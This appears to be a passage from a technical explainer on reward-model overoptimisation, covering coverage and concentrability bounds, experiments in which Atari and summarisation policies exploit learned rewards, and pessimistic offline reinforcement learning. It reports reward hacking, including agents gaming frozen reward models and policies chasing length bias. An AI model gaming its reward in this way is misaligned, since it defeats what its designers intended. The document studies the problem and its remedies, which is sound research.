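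In the worked example, the learned reward is 1 too high in a single state, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.0001. The uniform error is 1. If the training distribution is the reference policy's own, the average error is √(0.0001 × 1²) = 0.01. The two measures differ by a factor of 100, and how relevant each is depends on what the policy does:

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the error in its score | Actual overestimate |
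|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Always the common state | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Common state 99%, overestimated state 1% | 1.99 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| All 100 rare states equally often | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Common state 50%, overestimated state 50% | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one correctly scored rare state | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the overestimated state | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

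The policy in the last row maximises the learned reward. Its coverage coefficient is 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so the bound is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, and the actual overestimate is also 1. The average error was small only because the overestimated state was rare, but this policy spends all its time in that state.

The row above it has the same coefficient and the same bound, but no overestimate. The coefficient measures how badly the learned reward could misjudge a policy, given its average error, but doesn't depend on where the errors are. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality only when the ratio μ/d is proportional to the error, meaning the policy has moved towards each state in proportion to how much the learned reward overestimates it. A policy chosen for other reasons would match that pattern only by accident, but training against the learned reward pushes the policy towards the match.

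### Two policies in the regret bound

The regret of the optimised policy depends on two errors, as the three brackets showed. Applying the coverage bound to each of them gives

regret ≤ [ √C(π*) + √C(π̂) ] × average error

The first term is for the comparison policy π*, which is usually the best policy under the true reward. Its coverage is fixed before training starts and doesn't depend on the mistakes in the learned reward. In the example, the best policy always goes to the common state, so this term is about 0.01.

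The second term belongs to the chosen policy π̂, and training can make it very large. Training moves the policy toward whatever the learned reward overestimates, and if that is something rare, concentrating on it raises the coefficient. The second term is 1 in the example, so the regret bound is 1.01. The actual regret is 0.5, because the true return is 0.5 for the best policy and 0 for the chosen one. The bound is higher because it treats the middle bracket as zero, while the chosen policy beats the best one by 0.5 on the learned reward, which reduces the regret by the same amount.

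In a language model, small changes to each token's probability can have the same effect. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a 20-token response from 0.45 to 0.9. The probability of the whole response rises by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and the model now gives that response 12% of the time. This response alone adds about 127,000 to the coverage coefficient. If the average error is 0.01, the bound allows an error as large as 3.6 in the policy's score, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

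A designer can lower the coefficient by collecting labels from the policy as it changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. If a tenth of the training data comes from the current policy, anything the policy does is at least a tenth as likely in the training data as under the policy, so the coefficient cannot exceed 10. In the example, the coefficient of the policy that always goes to the overestimated state falls from 10,000 to 10. The bound stays at 1, however, because the average error under the new mixture rises from 0.01 to 0.32. The benefit comes when the designer refits the reward, because the overestimated state now has a thousand times more weight in the fitting loss.

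When a model can represent the true reward, its average error typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. The number of labels must therefore grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient to keep the second term constant. The designer in the example would need about 10,000 times as many labels to score the optimised policy as accurately as the reference policy.

### Concentrability

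These ideas come from work on value functions, where the errors are harder to track. Munos's 2003 paper dealt with approximate policy iteration, in which an algorithm repeatedly estimates the value of its current policy and then improves the policy using the estimates. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gave bounds of the same type for a method that updates the value estimates directly, much as Q-learning does. (An Lp norm is a kind of average, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square.)

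An error in a value estimate at one state also affects the estimates for states that lead to it, and the policy changes from one round to the next, so the data must cover more than the states that one policy visits. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, state this coverage condition in a simple form that they credit to Munos (2003). They consider every distribution over states and actions that an agent could produce by following any policy, including one that changes over time, for any number of steps. The concentrability coefficient is the smallest number C such that none of these distributions gives any state and action more than C times its probability in the data. In their theorems, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to C.

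Chen and Jiang used a family of decision trees to prove that even a designer who chooses the data well cannot always keep C small. The agent starts at the root, picks a branch at each level, and receives a reward only at a leaf. The reward is 1 with probability one half at every leaf except one, where the probability is slightly higher. The tree is about 1/(1 − γ) levels deep, so with two actions and a discount factor of 0.95 it has 20 levels and about a million leaves.

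Whatever distribution the designer chooses, at least one leaf has a probability of at most one in a million, so C is at least a million. An algorithm can find the better leaf only by sampling the leaves, and it has to sample each one many times to detect a small difference. Even an algorithm that can explore the tree freely needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the depth. The tree's structure is known and is the same throughout the family, so the only difficulty is that the rewards are unknown.

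The result is a worst case, because knowing the reward at one leaf gives almost no information about the reward at another. Chen and Jiang also describe environments where C stays small, such as a grid world in which the agent sees images. The number of different images may be unlimited, but each image depends only on the agent's cell. For some data distribution, C then equals the number of cells times the number of actions, which is 200 for 50 cells and four actions. With uniformly distributed data, C can be far larger, since it may grow with the total number of states and actions.

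### The worst ratio and the average ratio

Chen and Jiang's coefficient depends on the highest value of μ/d at any state and action. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound uses the average value of μ/d, which is never higher than the maximum and is often much lower.

The worst ratio can be much larger than the average one. For the policy that goes to the common state 99% of the time and to the overestimated state 1% of the time, the ratio is 1 in the common state and 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the overestimated one. The worst ratio is therefore 100, while the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The coverage bound on the error in this policy's estimated reward is 0.1 with the worst ratio and 0.014 with the average ratio, compared with an actual error of 0.01.

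For value functions, Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the loss depends on the expected value of a squared probability ratio, whereas earlier results had suggested that it depends on the ratio's largest value. If d is the distribution of the data and μ is the distribution of what the policy visits, averaging the squared ratio over the data is the same as averaging the ratio itself over what the policy visits, since Σ d × (μ/d)² = Σ μ × (μ/d). *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) returns to the stricter 2003 condition because its method assumes very little about the value function, and its analysis is hard to extend to weaker coverage conditions.

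The difference can be very large for language models. These usually turn a network's scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, a form called softmax. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that softmax policies can have an exponentially large worst ratio while the average ratio stays modest. A single response that the reference policy almost never gives can make the worst ratio huge, but it hardly affects the average if the new policy also gives it very rarely.

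The worst ratio has the advantage of working with a weaker measure of error, the mean absolute reward error in the data. The error in a policy's score is at most the worst ratio times this mean. For the 99% policy, that limit is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which equals the actual error. A designer who knows only the root-mean-square error of 0.01 would get a limit of 1 from the same calculation.

### Coverage of all policies and of one

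A bound for a single policy, whichever ratio it uses, helps a designer only if that policy is known. Nobody knows before training which policy will have the highest learned return, so a guarantee for plain maximisation of the learned reward has to hold for every policy that training might choose. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Jamieson makes the same point about learning values from a fixed dataset. The proof needs coverage of all policies because it uses the visits of both the best policy and the one that the algorithm returns.

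All-policy coverage is a very strong requirement. In a one-step problem with K options, at least one option has a training probability of 1/K or less, so a policy that always picks it has a coefficient of at least K, even if the training data is perfectly uniform. For the language model with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, the bound is meaningless unless the designer limits which policies training can reach or assumes something about the form of the reward.

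*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses a choice between two actions to argue that the requirement is also unreasonable. The data contain the good action often and the bad one rarely, so it should be easy to learn to take the good action. No one wants a policy that takes the bad one, yet the standard theorems require a coefficient large enough for that policy too. If the bad action makes up one in 10,000 samples, the theorems require 10,000 times as much data as the good policy needs.

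Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover the comparison policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it by the worst ratio for the best policy, and describes a dataset with a coefficient close to 1 as expert data because it resembles the data the best policy would produce. The dataset in the rare-state example is of this kind, since the best policy has a coefficient of 1.01, although covering all policies requires a coefficient of 10,000.

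Huang, Zhan and their co-authors explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage holds for any comparison policy, so the learned policy must be nearly as good as every policy that the data cover well. The reference policy covers itself with a coefficient of 1, so the learned policy is also never much worse than the policy the designer started with. They add that maximising the learned reward alone has no such guarantee, because its performance depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. Existing algorithms that need only single-policy coverage work by penalising choices that the data cover poorly.

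### A limit on every sampling-based method

Those algorithms remove the second term of the regret bound but not the first. A designer might hope that a clever enough method could find the best policy even if it is poorly covered.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* contains a theorem that rules this out in general. The setting is a language model answering a single prompt, with a fixed learned reward whose average error on the reference policy's responses is ε. An algorithm may draw as many responses from the reference policy as it likes, and it sees the probability and learned reward of each. Huang and colleagues proved that for any such algorithm, and for any coverage level C from 16 up to the highest that any policy can have, there is a case with these properties in which the regret is at least

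¼ × √(C × ε²)

The case consists of a true reward, a learned reward with the stated average error, and a comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C. This lower limit differs from the coverage bound, √C times the average error, only by a constant factor.

A simplified version of the problem shows why no algorithm can avoid the loss. Suppose two groups of responses, A and B, each have a probability of 0.01 under the reference policy. The true reward is 0.14 for one group and 0 for the other group and all remaining responses. The learned reward is 0.07 for both groups and correct everywhere else. It is therefore off by 0.07 in each group, and the average error is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.07²), or about 0.01. The best policy chooses only from the better group, so its coverage coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100.

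The algorithm's observations don't depend on which group is better. If it favours A, it does badly when B is better, and vice versa. Its best strategy is to split its choices evenly, which earns 0.07 on average and has a regret of 0.07. For these values of C and ε, the general theorem guarantees a regret of at least ¼ × √100 × 0.01 = 0.025. This bound is below 0.07 because the theorem covers every reference policy, including those that cannot be divided so neatly.

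Drawing more samples does not help, because the missing information is about the true reward and the samples come only with learned rewards. New human labels would help, but the theorem doesn't cover algorithms that collect them. It also doesn't imply that every learned reward with this average error causes such a loss. Huang and colleagues add that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be too cautious in practice.

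They also cite evidence that language models often cover good responses reasonably well on standard tasks. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, a policy that gives only its correct answers, in the same proportions, has a coverage coefficient of 20. With an average error of 0.01, the theorem then shows that a regret of only about 0.011 is unavoidable in some cases, although the true worst case could be higher.

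The rare-state example is even more favourable. The best policy there has a coefficient of 1.01, far below the range where the theorem applies, but maximising the learned reward still gives a regret of 0.5. A method that ignored every state with a reference probability below 0.001 would choose the common state and have zero regret.

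## Learned rewards exploited in experiments, 2017 to 2022, and what later tests add

The bounds above describe the worst case. To see what goes wrong in practice, researchers trained agents on learned rewards and tracked the true reward separately. They used tasks where they could measure the true reward, such as video games with a score or short texts that people can judge.

### Atari agents trained on old labels

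Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. To see how much this mattered, they also trained agents with a reward model fitted only to comparisons collected at the start. In this test, a program labeled each comparison by picking the clip with the higher game score, so the labels contained no human error.

These agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues blame the change during training in how often the agent visited each state (its occupancy measure), which left the reward model with only part of the true reward.

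The Pong failure probably involves a rare state whose learned reward was too low rather than too high. The early clips came from an untrained agent, so they presumably showed many lost points and very few won. If the reward model therefore gave too little reward for winning a point, training would not have taught the agent to do it. This kind of loss belongs to the regret bound's term for the best policy, which the early clips barely covered. A penalty on unfamiliar states would not have helped, because winning a point was itself unfamiliar.

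*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found clearer cases of overestimation. Its agents played nine Atari games. Each agent first imitated an expert, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. After a successful run, the researchers froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

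The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward from the beginning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed.

The comparisons used to train the frozen reward model came only from the first agent's training, so the second agent could reach situations that nobody had labelled. The pattern across games fits this explanation, since the three games are the hardest of the nine to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so scarce that many pairs of clips contained none, which left few informative labels.

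However, Ibarz and colleagues also point to an error that doesn't depend on rare states. The learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model gives a reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent could collect that reward indefinitely by approaching the key and backing away. This could happen even if the first agent had passed through that spot many times.

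### Summaries that people liked less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect with language models and human judges. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. The reference policy was a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

The researchers measured how far training had moved each policy by its KL divergence from the reference policy. This is the average, over summaries the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each summary is under the new policy than under the reference policy. By varying the strength of a penalty on this divergence, which kept policies closer to the reference policy, they trained a range of policies on the same reward model. They then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written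 ones.

People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation. With more optimisation, their approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the learned reward was negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the reference policy. Over a 48-token summary that is about 5.2 per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote around 180 times the probability that the reference policy would have given it.

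The reward model's training data came from much closer to the supervised models. Apart from the human-written summaries, every summary in its roughly 47,000 comparisons came from a supervised model or from a policy within a KL divergence of 3.2 of one. The reward model was therefore useful near its training data and misleading far from it. This is good evidence that leaving the training distribution is harmful, but the experiment tracked whole policies, so it doesn't show which summaries had the largest reward errors or how rare those summaries were.

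### The overoptimisation curves

Human judgements are too expensive to measure this decline in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Since the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, mistakes by human labellers cannot explain any difference between proxy and gold.

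They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence is usually calculated as

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

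Best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gold reward here is the improvement over the reference policy, and the bracket in both formulas is the average improvement per unit of distance. The coefficient α sets the starting level of this average, and β sets how quickly it falls as the policy moves away from the reference. The average falls linearly with d for best-of-N but only with the logarithm of d for reinforcement learning. The values of α and β depend on both the method and the reward model. The second formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

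Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. It returns to zero at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples.

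Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

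The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the quality of the reward model largely determines where gold reward peaks, although two policy sizes are limited evidence.

The averages hide a lot of variation. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

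| Samples drawn | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado is a small example of the optimizer's curse. It took many samples to find an answer that the proxy overrated badly enough to score above the correct one. The table also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scored a pothole above a sponge. Its scores are a substitute for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues warn that results may differ with real people because reward models tend to make similar errors.

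### Noise or unfamiliar responses

Random noise alone could make a policy disappoint, as it does in Smith and Winkler's examples. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The average gold score among responses with a given proxy score then rises linearly with that proxy score, and the slope is the factor b from the Bayesian correction. Because b is always positive, selecting for a higher proxy score with this kind of noise should still increase the gold score, though by less than expected.

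Since the gold score did fall, they attribute most of the decline, and hence most of β, to the reward model failing on responses unlike those in its training data. They take the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score as a measure of how much optimisation went into selecting noise.

This reading is plausible, but it depends on ruling out one alternative, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a policy's responses are. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, and Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move away from the reference policy in ways unrelated to the reward.

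### Measurements from 2024 and 2026

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these policies can still overoptimise, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. GPT-4 judged the responses in place of people. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fit the win rates here, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

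Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the number of training comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it on newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N could reach.

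This peak rose very slowly, roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and doubling that to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

The rule comes from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any other response. The best anyone can do is pick the best labelled response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of responses suit any given prompt, the expected gain is at most

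σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

This has the same form as the limit on the highest of n random errors in the optimizer's curse, since both concern the largest of many normal variables. Limiting the KL divergence to K separately caps the gain at σ × √(2K). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a designer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller limit wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

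For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the data show roughly logarithmic growth and don't determine the exact formula. The results were similar when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning. They did not train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

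The good fit also doesn't prove that the model describes what happened. In the model, useful choices are always labelled responses, but the test prompts were new, so none of the responses to them had labels, and the proxies must have generalised from other prompts. The experiment does show that collecting more comparisons from the same reference policy brings rapidly diminishing returns.

### Errors on familiar responses

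A policy can also exploit reward errors in responses that are common in the training data. Suppose the learned reward is 0.2 too high for the longest fifth of the reference policy's answers and correct for the rest. The root-mean-square error is √(0.2 × 0.2²), or about 0.09. A policy that gives only those long answers, in the same proportions, has a coverage coefficient of just 5, but its score is 0.2 too high. More labels will not fix the problem if the people who provide them share the bias.

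A preference for length is the best-known example. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time but the reward model only 66% (the paper's main text gives 63%). These were ordinary summaries like those in the training data.

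The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Human labels can introduce other biases. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. These annotators judged the agent's current behaviour throughout training, so a lack of coverage was not the cause. Random mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels also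 did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

In practice, the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. A reward model that keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps is wrong about unfamiliar responses, like the straight line fitted to short answers earlier. But longer answers may also score well only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case adding words never makes an answer better. Gao and colleagues expect the latter error to look much like random noise in their curves.

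The 2024 tests of direct alignment suggest that length is only part of the problem. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length in the training objective did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A designer can use a careful test set to look for biases on familiar responses, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their edited summaries.

### Fresh labels during training

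The most direct remedy for errors on unfamiliar responses is to label what the policy currently does. Ibarz and colleagues divided training into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps and kept the reward fixed within each round. After each round, an annotator compared clips drawn at random from the agent's latest play, and the researchers updated the reward model using all the comparisons so far. If the agent had begun to exploit an error, the clips would show it, and the annotator would prefer other clips. The exploited state would then no longer be rare in the data, so the next update could correct its reward.

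In their experiments, exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model. Even with online training, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

This delay is expected because an exploit must become fairly common before random clips will show it. The schedule started at roughly 50 comparisons per round and ended at about 5, which use 10 clips. At that final rate, an exploit that takes up 1% of the agent's time would appear in a clip about once every ten rounds, or every million steps. One that takes up half its time would appear almost immediately. Checking random clips works in a game, where a few million bad steps do no harm, but is less suitable when a rare action could cause serious damage the first time.

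Asking people to label the clips on which several reward models disagree most might speed up the detection of reward errors. Christiano and colleagues tried this and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it.

The cost of labelling depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. Summaries take longer to judge than video clips, and Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling for their dataset of about 65,000 comparisons.

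Stiennon and colleagues collected new labels in large batches instead of continuously. After training policies on the reward model whose scores had eventually stopped matching people's preferences, they collected almost 8,300 comparisons between pairs of summaries from two of those policies, which had KL divergences of 9.4 and 19. They trained a new reward model on these comparisons, the earlier data and other new comparisons. The final policy of the same size reached a KL divergence of 18, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The researchers also improved the data cleaning and training settings, so the new labels may not fully explain this result.

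Labels on an optimised policy are also less reliable. When two summaries came from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for the easiest comparisons. (Guessing would give 50%.)

Relabelling did not fix every error. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, the final smaller reward model gave a summary a higher score 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added at the end. The larger model did so 25% of the time.

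Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much repeated relabelling could help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on the current policy's responses at the start of each stage. If every stage follows the same curve, the gold reward gained in each one is (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)). Adding up the k stages gives

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

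Relabelling therefore adds β × d × ln k compared with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Relabelling doesn't change the α term, so in this calculation it doesn't reduce the loss from selecting noise.

Gao and colleagues calculated this result but did not test it. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the original one was around the reference policy, and that the distances covered in separate stages add up. Taken literally, it implies that the highest achievable gold reward grows in proportion to the number of stages, without limit. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of stages, and they leave finding that maximum to further research.

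## Pessimism about poorly covered states, 2020 to 2023

Collecting fresh labels throughout training is often too slow or expensive, so many designers use a fixed dataset. Pessimism is a safer way to use such a dataset. It scores each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value, so uncertainty lowers a policy's score. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." They acknowledge that the idea is older than their paper, but they prove why it helps against the optimizer's curse.

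### Underestimates and overestimates

Their first theorem applies to any choice based on estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and g(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + maxₓ [g(x) − f(x)]

The left-hand side is the regret. Inside the braces, f(x*) − f(x) is how much worse x is than the best option, and f(x) − g(x) is how far the estimate for x is below its true value. The final term is the largest overestimate of any option.

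To prove this, take any option x, then add and subtract g(x) and g(x̂):

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of one option, so it is at most the largest overestimate. The remaining bracket, f(x*) − g(x), equals the sum inside the braces. The argument works for every x, including the one that makes that sum smallest.

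This resembles the earlier proof that regret is at most twice the uniform error, but it keeps the signs of the errors. An estimate can badly undervalue any number of good options without causing regret, provided it is about right for one of them, but a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. In the example with 101 states, the common state is the best one and has an exact estimate, so the term in braces is 0. The overestimated rare state makes the other term 1, so the theorem allows a regret of up to 1, compared with an actual regret of 0.5.

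No tighter bound of this form is possible. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, and both have an estimate of 1. If the decision-maker breaks the tie in favour of the worthless option, the regret is 1 and so is the bound. (The paper breaks the tie the other way, presumably by mistake, since the regret would then be 0.)

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Now suppose the designer knows, for each option, a number u(x) that the error in its estimate cannot exceed. The designer ranks the options by g(x) − u(x) instead of g(x). This lower score never exceeds the true value, so the overestimation term is at most zero. The lower score can undervalue an option by up to 2u(x), which gives

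regret ≤ minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + 2u(x) }

The bound is small if the value of one good option is nearly certain, and the uncertainty of the others no longer matters. To achieve this, the penalty has to vary between options, since subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time, and the dataset contains one trial of each. About ten of these bad actions will have succeeded in their only trial, so their average reward is 1, while the good action has almost certainly failed at least once and averages slightly less. Choosing the action with the highest average therefore almost always selects a bad one.

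Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a lower limit on each action's success rate. At 95% confidence for all 1,000 actions together, the limit is about 0.97 for the good action and 0 for an action that succeeded in its only trial. The pessimistic choice, which is the action with the highest limit, is therefore correct.

The penalty must account for the number of options. In the earlier example with labelled states, the common states were worth 1 and the rare ones 0, but the highest estimate in each group was about 1.02 and 3.24, respectively. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 1.00 and 1.24, so the policy still chooses a rare state. A penalty large enough to cover all 1,010 states at once, with 95% confidence, is about 4.5 standard deviations. This lowers the scores to 0.97 and −1.2, so the policy chooses a common state. Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, this calculation needs no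 prior for the true values, but it does need a reliable limit on the errors.

### Three methods for a fixed dataset

Buckman and colleagues then apply the theorem to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The options are now policies, and the agent has to estimate both the rewards and how actions change the state. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is at most U(π). This bound is calculated by bounding the error for a single step at each state and action, then adding up these bounds along the policy's path. The bound for one step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations of that state and action.

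They compare three families of methods. In the table, gap(π) is the difference in true value between the best policy and π, and α sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score of a policy π | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Estimated value | min [gap(π) + U(π)] + max U(π) |
| Uncertainty-aware | Estimated value − α × U(π) | min [gap(π) + (1 + α) × U(π)] + (1 − α) × max U(π) |
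| Proximal | Estimated value − α × D(π) | min [gap(π) + U(π) + α × D(π)] + max [U(π) − α × D(π)] |

Suppose the data determine the value of the best policy to within 0.02, while the value of some other policy could be off by 1. The naive limit is then 1.02, and the uncertainty-aware method lowers it to 0.53 when α is 0.5 and to 0.04 when α is 1. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Their limit doesn't show this, because it never gets worse as α rises to 1. A smaller α may still work better in practice, since actual errors are usually well below their limits.

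Proximal methods penalise a policy π for departing from the one that generated the data. The penalty, D(π), adds up the share of probability that π moves to different actions in each state along its path, then multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − γ)². This is a crude upper bound on how much more uncertain π can be than the data policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000, but a policy's total reward cannot exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. If the penalty's weight α is 0.01 or more, the penalty for any departure is therefore at least as large as the possible gain, and the method imitates the data.

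The deeper weakness of D(π) is that it does not depend on the amount of data. A thousand successful trials of an unusual action do not reduce the penalty for taking it more often, so a proximal method may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues show that the uncertainty-aware penalty reduces to the proximal one if the designer assumes the largest possible error everywhere.

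Pessimism can also favour policies that randomise between actions. Suppose a state has two actions with two observations each. Under one version of the limit, the uncertainty for a policy that takes one of them with probability p is proportional to √(p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2). This is 0.71 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.5 for one that takes each action half the time.

### Gridworld and MinAtar

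How badly the naive method does in practice depends on how often its worst case occurs, and Buckman and colleagues argue that it is common. Most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and very few good ones, and a dataset leaves the value of most policies uncertain. The naive method will probably overestimate some of these policies and pick one of them, which is likely to be bad because most policies are. The argument is plausible, but it relies on the assumption that errors are spread roughly at random across policies.

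They tested the three families, along with plain imitation, on an eight-by-eight grid in which moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. One experiment used 2,000 transitions and varied the data policy from random to optimal. Another varied the dataset size from 1 to 200,000 transitions, with a data policy that acted at random half the time. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

The results broadly agreed with the theory. The naive method needed varied data, because a nearly deterministic data policy leaves many states unvisited. The proximal method behaved like a somewhat better version of imitation, and the uncertainty-aware method outperformed it. However, the researchers chose α by manual search. They note that tuning α requires trying out policies in the environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset cannot do.

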